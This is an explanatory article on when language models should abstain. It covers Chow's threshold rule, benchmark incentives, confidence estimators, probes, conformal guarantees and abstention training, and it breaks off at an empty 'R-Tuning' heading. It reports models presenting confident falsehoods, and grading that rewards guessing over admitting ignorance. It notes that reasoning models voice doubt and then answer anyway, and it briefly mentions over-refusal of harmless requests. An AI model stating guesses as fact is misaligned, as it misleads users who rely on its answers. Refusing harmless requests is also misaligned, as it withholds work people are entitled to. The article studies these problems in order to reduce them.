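# When Language Models Should Decline to Answer: Abstention and Hallucination

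## What abstention is and what it costs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. When asked for a fact, it usually produces something of the right form, such as a date for a birthday, whether or not its training text supplied the fact. Researchers call it a *hallucination* when a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. *Abstention* is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that abstains when unsure gives fewer false answers than one that always answers, but it also withholds some answers that would have been right. Developers therefore have to decide how many right answers they will give up to avoid a false one.

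In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, an example that opens their 2026 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked where the abbreviation came from.

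Question-answering tests classify each response as right, wrong or an abstention, and count every wrong answer as a hallucination, however hesitant its wording. Kalai and colleagues concede that this simplification leaves no room for hedges such as "I would guess", but it makes the drawbacks of abstaining countable.

### Three grounds for declining

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey whose journal version followed in 2025, define abstention as refusing to answer a query, and they treat it as a matter of degree. A partial abstention might disclaim any knowledge and then venture an answer anyway. They give three grounds on which a system should decline:

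- The query has no usable answer, because it is ambiguous, lacks context or asks for something nobody could know.
- The model lacks the knowledge.
- Human values forbid an answer, for instance because it would endanger someone or breach their privacy.

Their formal version gives each ground a score between 0 and 1. For a query x and a candidate answer y, a(x) measures how answerable the query is, c(x, y) how confident the model is in the answer, and h how well the query and answer accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. In between, a function M combines the scores into a degree of abstention. The designer chooses M, which can be a weighted average, a logical rule or a set of thresholds, so the formula doesn't settle the hard question of how low confidence may fall before the system should abstain.

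That question mainly concerns cases where the model lacks knowledge. A right answer exists in those cases, and by abstaining the model gives up its chance of guessing it. If a query has no answer, the model loses nothing by abstaining. If a request is dangerous, being able to answer correctly is no reason to answer, since accurate instructions for making a poison are worse than inaccurate ones. (Models also refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous, a form of over-abstention with its own causes and remedies.)

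### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best tradeoff between errors and rejections for recognition systems that can leave an input unclassified.

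Kalai and colleagues give an equivalent form that is easier to explain to a test-taker, in which a wrong answer scores zero and a blank earns partial credit of t. A student who gets 75% credit for a blank should answer only when more than 75% sure. A builder can think of L as the number of right answers worth giving up to prevent one wrong one. That number varies by use, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate by contrasting a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

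In an invented example, a model faces ten questions, and its best answers have these probabilities of being right: 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Three measures describe the results at a given threshold. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that the model answers. *Risk* is the share of its answers that are wrong. *Error share* is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those it declines to answer.

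| Answer when | Expected right | Expected wrong | Coverage | Risk | Error share | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 5.85 | 4.15 | 100% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 1.70 | −6.60 |
| p > 0.5 | 4.85 | 1.15 | 60% | 19.2% | 11.5% | 3.70 | 1.40 |
| p > 0.75 | 3.55 | 0.45 | 40% | 11.3% | 4.5% | 3.10 | 2.20 |

Each threshold scores highest under its matching penalty. As the threshold rises, the model loses more right answers for each wrong one it avoids. Moving from no threshold to 0.5 removes 3 wrong answers and 1 right one, which is worthwhile under most penalties. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 removes only 0.7 wrong answers and 1.3 right ones, because the model would probably have got the newly dropped questions right.

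The threshold sets the minimum confidence the model needs to answer, while risk is the error rate across all the answers it gives. Most of those answers are more certain than the minimum, so a threshold of 0.5 does not imply a risk of 50%. Error share falls faster than risk because its denominator also includes abstentions, so a developer who reports only error share can improve it by making the model abstain more often.

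Part of the loss in the table is unavoidable at any threshold, given the model's probabilities. A judge who knew in advance which answers were right would give 5.85 right answers and no wrong ones. The model has only its probabilities, so the best it can do at L = 1 is 4.85 right answers and 1.15 wrong ones. More knowledge or a web search can reduce this loss by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

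The rest of the loss comes from the model misjudging which of its answers are likely to be right, and this part is avoidable. If the model could not tell its ten questions apart, it might put the chance of being right at 0.585 for each. That estimate is correct on average but doesn't help the model choose which questions to answer. At L = 1 it would answer everything and score 1.70 instead of 3.70. At L = 3 it would decline everything and score 0 instead of 2.20. If it instead answered six questions at random, matching the 60% coverage in the second row, it would get 3.51 right and 2.49 wrong on average.

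Overconfidence is easier to fix than a bad ranking, which no threshold can repair. A model that ranks its questions correctly but overestimates its chance of being right on all of them might also answer the two questions with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. It would then score 3.10 at L = 1, but a builder who noticed the overconfidence could recover the whole loss by raising the threshold.

### Why models guess

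Kalai and colleagues trace models' guessing to two stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They prove that a model trained this way would produce some falsehoods even if the text contained none.

The argument treats generating text as a classification problem. Given a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, a classifier accepts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier does well on it and the model seldom misspells. But if a stranger's birthday never occurred in training, no classifier can pick it out from the other 364 dates, because birthdays follow no pattern.

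For arbitrary facts of this sort they put a number on the floor. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose question occurs, with an answer, exactly once. It matters because of an old estimate of Alan Turing's: the share of things seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next draw will be something never seen at all. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. A pretrained model that answers as readily as its training text does will get nearly all of those wrong. In full, with probability of at least 99%,

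error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

m is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term is about 12 points with a million examples and half a point with a billion.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all responses it rates above 1/m and the total probability those responses have in the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is above zero the model could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would equal the share of the text's questions that come with an answer. The theorem therefore constrains models that imitate their text faithfully,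 but it doesn't prevent later training from making a model depart from that text.

The setting is simplified, with random answers and only one wording for each fact. Rare facts also don't account for all hallucinations. Models have fabricated book and article references, even though authors and publishers repeat such references many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may happen because neural networks store these records poorly.

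OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, points out that hallucination is not inevitable, despite results like this one, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Even a small model can do this. One that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer. The argument is correct, but a model that declines every question would also avoid hallucination, so the argument doesn't show how many useful answers a model would give up by abstaining.

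Later training partly teaches models to abstain, but grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This makes L = 0 and therefore t = 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Guessing a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers rely partly on such scores when they choose training data and methods and decide which models to release.

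Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, using leaderboards from mid-2025. Nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where another model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 there, and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score below a hallucination.

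Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much this can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. Still, more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, and at L = 1 both models would have scored below a model that always abstained.

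### The tradeoff in current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalizes errors, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models get hard factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, without web search or other tools. The prompt says that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

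The *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring above with L = 1. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth of 36 in the original results of November 2025. The top model then scored 4.8. Models have since improved a great deal, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same version of the benchmark.

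Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier ones that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from the earlier version. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings from early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a *hallucination rate* of 11%, which Artificial Analysis computes as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not right. It therefore answered about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

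Which model is better depends on L. Fable 5.1 leads by 9 points on accuracy alone, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 8 at L = 1. Based on these rounded figures, the two models would tie at L of about 0.5. At L = 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score roughly 45 and Fable 5.1 roughly 2. Fable 5.1 answers about 27 more questions in every hundred, getting about 9 more right and 17 more wrong. It is the better choice for a user who minds a wrong answer less than half as much as they value a right one.

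The comparison holds each model's behaviour fixed. Because the two models answer different shares of the questions, it does not show whether Fable 5.1 judges its own answers badly or just has a lower threshold for answering. Fable 5.1 might match the other model if it withheld its least certain answers.

Gains in accuracy have not reliably come with more abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the benchmark's first version. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, which left the net score unchanged.

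The hallucination rate's denominator includes every question the model didn't answer correctly, even those it declined, so a model that knows very little can get a low rate by declining most questions. In the first-version standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in May that the model declined the vast majority of the questions. Its net score was −1, which together with the 1% hallucination rate implies an accuracy of 1% or less.

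The larger MiniCPM5-2B shows how much the hallucination rate can differ from risk. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, with a hallucination rate of 22%. That rate is far lower than Fable 5.1's, but about seven in ten of the answers MiniCPM5-2B gave were wrong, compared with about one in four for Fable 5.1.

| Model (benchmark version) | Right | Wrong | Neither | Risk | Hallucination rate |
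|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% |
| MiniCPM5-2B (v1) | 8% | 20% | 72% | 72% | 22% |

*Calculated from rounded published figures, so rows may not add up to 100%. Risk here treats partly right answers as abstentions.*

The choice of denominator now affects headline scores. Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its main Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a mainstream score now penalises wrong answers.

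The hallucination rate can also rise when a model near the top of the table learns more. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 learned the answer to one on which it now abstains. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, and its wrong answers would stay at 22. But those 22 would be out of 31 questions it didn't answer correctly, down from 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%. In the Index, the two changes roughly cancel, so the model's score would barely improve.

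## Getting abstention without retraining: prompts, confidence scores and thresholds

A builder who cannot retrain a model can still make it abstain. The easiest way is to ask for abstention in the prompt, which leaves the decision to the model. *Selective answering* takes more work but lets the builder control when to abstain. The model answers every question, a *confidence estimator* scores each answer, and software withholds answers that score below a threshold.

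### Permission and stated penalties

The simplest prompt gives the model permission to say "I don't know", perhaps with a warning about the harm that wrong answers do. Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning on multiple-choice questions in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* Half of the questions had no right option except "I don't know/none of the above". On factual questions from the PopQA dataset, GPT-4 Turbo correctly declined 97.8% of the unanswerable questions with the warning, up from 83.6%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 91.2% to 87.0%. On exam-style questions, Mistral 7B, a weaker model, correctly declined 71.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 18.6%, but it also declined about 57% of the answerable ones, up from 9%. A warning can therefore make a model abstain more often on all questions without making it better at choosing when to abstain.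 Both models are now old, but this failure is still worth testing for.

A prompt that states the penalty for a wrong answer is more precise. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), for example, uses prompts that give the points for each outcome, with a penalty of up to 100 for a wrong answer. The model can then use Chow's rule to calculate the minimum confidence it needs to answer.

Kalai and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them that abstaining would earn credit of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter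 of a model's answers were wrong, even though its instructions were to answer only when at least 75% sure.

Other models have responded even less. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and found that abstention rates hardly changed. Telling the models to use their own stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference. It isn't clear why these results differ from those of Kalai and colleagues, though the models and questions were different. The use of penalties instead of thresholds may not be the reason, since Kalai and colleagues tried penalties in a small trial and got results similar to those with thresholds.

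The wording of a prompt can affect abstention more than the confidence threshold it sets. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) with Kalai and colleagues' rule. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were mostly reacting to the extra line, so the 91% rate alone is not evidence that they were being careful.

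A prompt that works for one model can also fail on another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time at all thresholds below 80% when given a threshold prompt written for GPT-4o. Of the 20 paraphrases the researchers then tried, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the prompt required complete certainty.

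Prompts therefore need testing on the model that will use them. Moon's check is easy to copy. It involves asking the same questions at several thresholds and looking for any that the model declines at a low threshold but answers at a higher one. No fixed set of beliefs can justify that pattern. Without the "I abstain" line, the pattern appeared on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model.

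### Checking two answers against each other

In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple addition to the prompt. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first one; otherwise, the model abstains. The check needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes three calls per question instead of one. It also misses any error that the model makes both times.

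| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score at L = 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, told never to abstain | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

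*Each cell gives the result without the check, then with it.*

With no rule in the prompt, the check cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%. Per hundred questions, the check removed 7 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so it improves the score at any penalty above about 0.23.

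A developer who judged the check by accuracy alone would still reject it, because all four models lost between 3 and 13 points of accuracy. Benchmark grading can keep a useful method out of released models in this way. When the prompt stated the rule, the check helped every model at both penalties. GPT-5's score rose from 0.50 to 0.51 at a penalty of 0 and from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1. Abstaining can't help at a penalty of 0, so there the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. A method that adapts to the stated rule therefore need not lose accuracy, but the original check still would if it kept abstaining.

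For GPT-5 at a penalty of 1, the check raised the score more than the stated rule did. The score was 0.18 with the rule alone, 0.28 with the check alone, and 0.30 with both.

### Four confidence estimators

Unlike the consistency check, which gives only a yes or a no, a confidence estimator gives a score, so the builder can decide how strict to be.

*Token log-probability* scores an answer by the probabilities the model gave its *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each possible next token a probability as it writes, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Longer answers have lower sums, so builders often divide by the number of tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, its total probability is 0.45, and its average log-probability is −0.40, equivalent to 0.67 per token. The score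 takes almost no extra computation, but the builder needs the token probabilities, which some commercial services hide. The score also mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. As *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) points out, a model may split its probability between phrasings that mean the same thing, which makes each one look less certain than it should.

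In *P(True)*, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model judges its own answer. The builder sends a second prompt with the question and the proposed answer, asking whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This takes one short extra call and again needs token probabilities. If a service doesn't provide them, the builder can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but Moon's small models gave nearly the same high figure for most answers. A model can also repeat its mistake when it judges the answer, because it is using the same knowledge.

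*Semantic entropy*, from Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, measures how much the meaning of an answer varies when the model answers repeatedly. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model can judge.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the total.

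Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, giving Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. Answers need to be grouped by meaning. If the six Canberra answers came in three wordings, two of each, counting each wording separately would raise the entropy to about 1.56. This version counts answers, while others weight them by their probabilities. The method takes a lot of computation because every question needs several full answers and then comparisons between them. It also misses errors that the model makes consistently, since a model that answers Sydney all ten times gets an entropy of 0.

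A *probe* reads the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. To build a probe, the builder has the model answer questions with known answers, records a hidden state for each, and labels each answer right or wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), one version uses the hidden state of the response's final token. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, then learns weights w and a constant b so that

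probability of being right = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state. Scoring a new answer takes a single multiplication and sum over that list, which is very cheap. A builder can also train a probe on the hidden state before the answer starts and so avoid generating answers that the system would withhold. But probes need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and they may rely on patterns specific to their training questions.

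### How the estimators compare

Researchers usually compare confidence estimators by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 estimators on four tasks and found none that was reliable on all of them. For a given model, the ranking of the estimators on one task barely predicted their ranking on another, with a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings were more consistent between models on short factual questions, with a correlation of 0.66. Most estimators worked moderately well on those questions, and the plain probability of the answer was a strong baseline given how little compute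 it needs. At spotting claims that a supplied document didn't support, many were close to chance, and for one model the length of the response was a better guide than any of the estimators. The three models tested, two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral 7B, date from 2023, so the exact ranking may not carry over to newer ones.

Results elsewhere vary just as widely. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 in one test and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, in another.

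Probes did well in two comparisons from 2026, though both gave them an advantage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a probe with the entropy of the model's first token, a score that is related to log-probability and takes little compute. The task was to pick out questions that a model had got wrong in all six attempts. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.15 for a Llama model and 0.11 for a Gemma model, and the two methods tied at 0.88 for a Qwen model. However, the probe had been trained on exactly these labels, while the entropy score needs no training.

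Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested how well detectors distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as reading-comprehension questions whose passage lacks the answer. Averaged over ten models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.53, while HaMI, a detector trained on hidden states, had one of about 0.84. Semantic entropy's low score partly reflects the task, since a model can give the same baseless answer to an unanswerable question every time.

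A builder with access to token probabilities can reasonably start with log-probability or P(True) and measure both on their own questions before trying repeated sampling, which takes more compute. A probe is worth trying if the model's internals and a few thousand labelled answers are available.

### What a probe may be reading

A probe that predicts right answers from a model's hidden state may be detecting something other than knowledge of the particular fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found internal signals for whether a model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Anthropic researchers then traced how such a signal affects abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and published the work in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their interpretability research site.

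Researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity in the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model had no information about the name, so these features stayed on and it declined to answer. When it was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered basketball.

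To test this account, the researchers switched features on and off. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

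The most useful example for builders in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concerns the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. When asked for a paper he had written, the model named a famous one he had no part in. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline. A probe trained mostly on famous and obscure names could fail in the same way, by measuring how familiar the subject is instead of whether the model knows the answer. Obscure questions about famous people are a good test of this.

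Nguyen and colleagues looked for a similar mechanism in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first token, they calculated a margin by taking the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracting the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or above.

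The researchers then gave each component of the network a gate that could scale down its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with training that favored open gates and then with training that favored closed ones. The components that mattered were those whose gates closed when training favored open gates or stayed open when it favored closed ones. They made up a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that promote answering generally act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer.

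Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. Removing the answer-promoting components also led to more answering overall, switching 31.7% of decisions to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. It lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. So the answer-promoting components also help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

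Strengthening the abstention-promoting components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Moving a threshold could produce much the same tradeoff. A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity worked better. It was right about whether to answer 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the model's own margin, and it cut abstentions on answerable questions to 12.7%. HaMI, which doesn't use the circuit, reached about 79%, so most of the gain seems to come from training a detector on some kind of internal activity.

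The two accounts are hard to reconcile. In Haiku, abstention appears to be the default, while in the open models the push to answer comes first. The teams used different models, methods and questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit may not help with those.

### Setting the threshold

Whichever estimator a builder uses, its raw scores are unlikely to be accurate probabilities. To set a threshold, the builder needs *held-out questions*, which have known answers, are similar to those users will ask, and played no part in writing the prompt or training the probe. The model answers all of them and the estimator scores each answer. For every possible threshold, the builder counts the right and wrong answers that score above it, then picks the threshold with the highest value of right − L × wrong.

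Alternatively, the builder can convert the scores into probabilities and apply t = L/(1 + L) directly. This makes it easy to change the penalty L later, because only t has to be recomputed. A common conversion method is isotonic regression, which fits a curve from scores to the share of right answers and never lets the curve fall as the score rises.

Converting the scores made a large difference in Moon's results. For OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, a threshold on raw P(True) scored −0.89 per question. Converting the scores with 100 labelled questions raised this to −0.04, still slightly worse than the 0 from always abstaining. The score was 0.02 with 200 labels and 0.04 with 2,540, so a couple of hundred labels brought most of the benefit in this case, although the gain over always abstaining was small.

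Across the 12 small models, with labels from the test questions themselves, the converted threshold led to answers on 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" prompt, the models answered 7% to 9% at all three values of t. The threshold clearly scored better at 0.5, mostly because the models answered more questions, but the difference at 0.75 was too small to be sure of.

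Even without labels, a threshold can improve on a model's own decisions about when to answer. Wang and colleagues applied Chow's rule to ten models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 and above, but all ten still scored below zero because they were too confident.

### Conformal abstention

A threshold that worked on held-out questions may have worked partly by luck. *Conformal abstention*, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, allows for this and gives a guarantee about future errors. The standard calculation is short. Let n be the number of held-out questions, α the largest error share that the builder will accept, and W the number of wrong answers that clear a given threshold. The builder chooses the lowest threshold for which

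(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 held-out questions and α = 5%, this is the lowest threshold that lets through no more than 49 wrong answers. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most 5%.

The added 1 counts the next question as a wrong answer. Suppose the builder could include that question's actual result, and chose the lowest threshold at which wrong answers made up at most α of all n + 1 questions. The real threshold is at least as strict, because it was chosen with the new question counted as wrong. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of producing a wrong answer is at most α.

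This guarantee limits the error share, not the risk. If the system answers 20% of questions and has an error share of 5%, a quarter of the answers users see are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over the held-out sets the builder might have drawn, so a particular threshold can do somewhat worse. It holds however bad the estimator is, because a poor estimator leads to more abstention.

A builder who wants to limit risk can choose a threshold on one set of questions and measure the risk at that threshold on another. If 10 of 200 answers above the threshold are wrong, the measured risk is 5%, and a standard binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the true risk is below 8.5%.

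All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the held-out ones. If users start asking harder questions, more wrong answers may clear the same threshold without any change in the calculated guarantee. Moon's thresholds had no conformal guarantee but relied on the same assumption. When Moon converted scores using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA at t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than always abstaining. When Moon converted scores using PopQA and applied the result to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" prompt at t = 0.5.

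Some methods keep adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests such methods on streams of 30,000 questions that switch between two datasets. These methods need someone to report whether the answers were right, which users often can't do. A builder without such reports can have people check a random sample of answers from the live system, including some it withheld, and reset the threshold when the error rate changes.

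## Training a model to say it does not know

*Abstention training* changes a model's weights so that the model itself determines when to abstain, whereas a confidence threshold leaves the model unchanged. The rest of the model's training usually works against this because it tends to reward guessing.

### What accuracy training does to abstention

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through *reinforcement learning*, in which an automatic check scores the model's responses and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A model that reasons longer might notice more often that a question has no answer.

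Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found the opposite. Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets and has over 35,000 questions that call for abstention because they lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Its main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Caveats and partial answers count as abstentions, a looser definition than in most factual tests.

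The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average, and lower even on maths and science questions, which reasoning training targets. Two pairs are limited evidence, but the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version from each stage of training, show a similar pattern. Training on example responses and human preferences mostly raised recall, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers then lowered it. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, similarly found internal signs that the models could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, even when they failed to abstain.

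A retest on mostly newer models gave the same result. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of reasoning and chat models with up to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions abstained less reliably, even though the prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain if it was. Evidence on larger commercial models is scarcer, but in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, GPT 5.4 abstained less when set to reason more.

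Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect by training four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. All the training problems had answers, and an abstention scored 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the training favoured guessing, as most benchmarks do.

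The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and reward "I don't know" on those. The same model then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed its behaviour until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training problems.

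### R-Tuning

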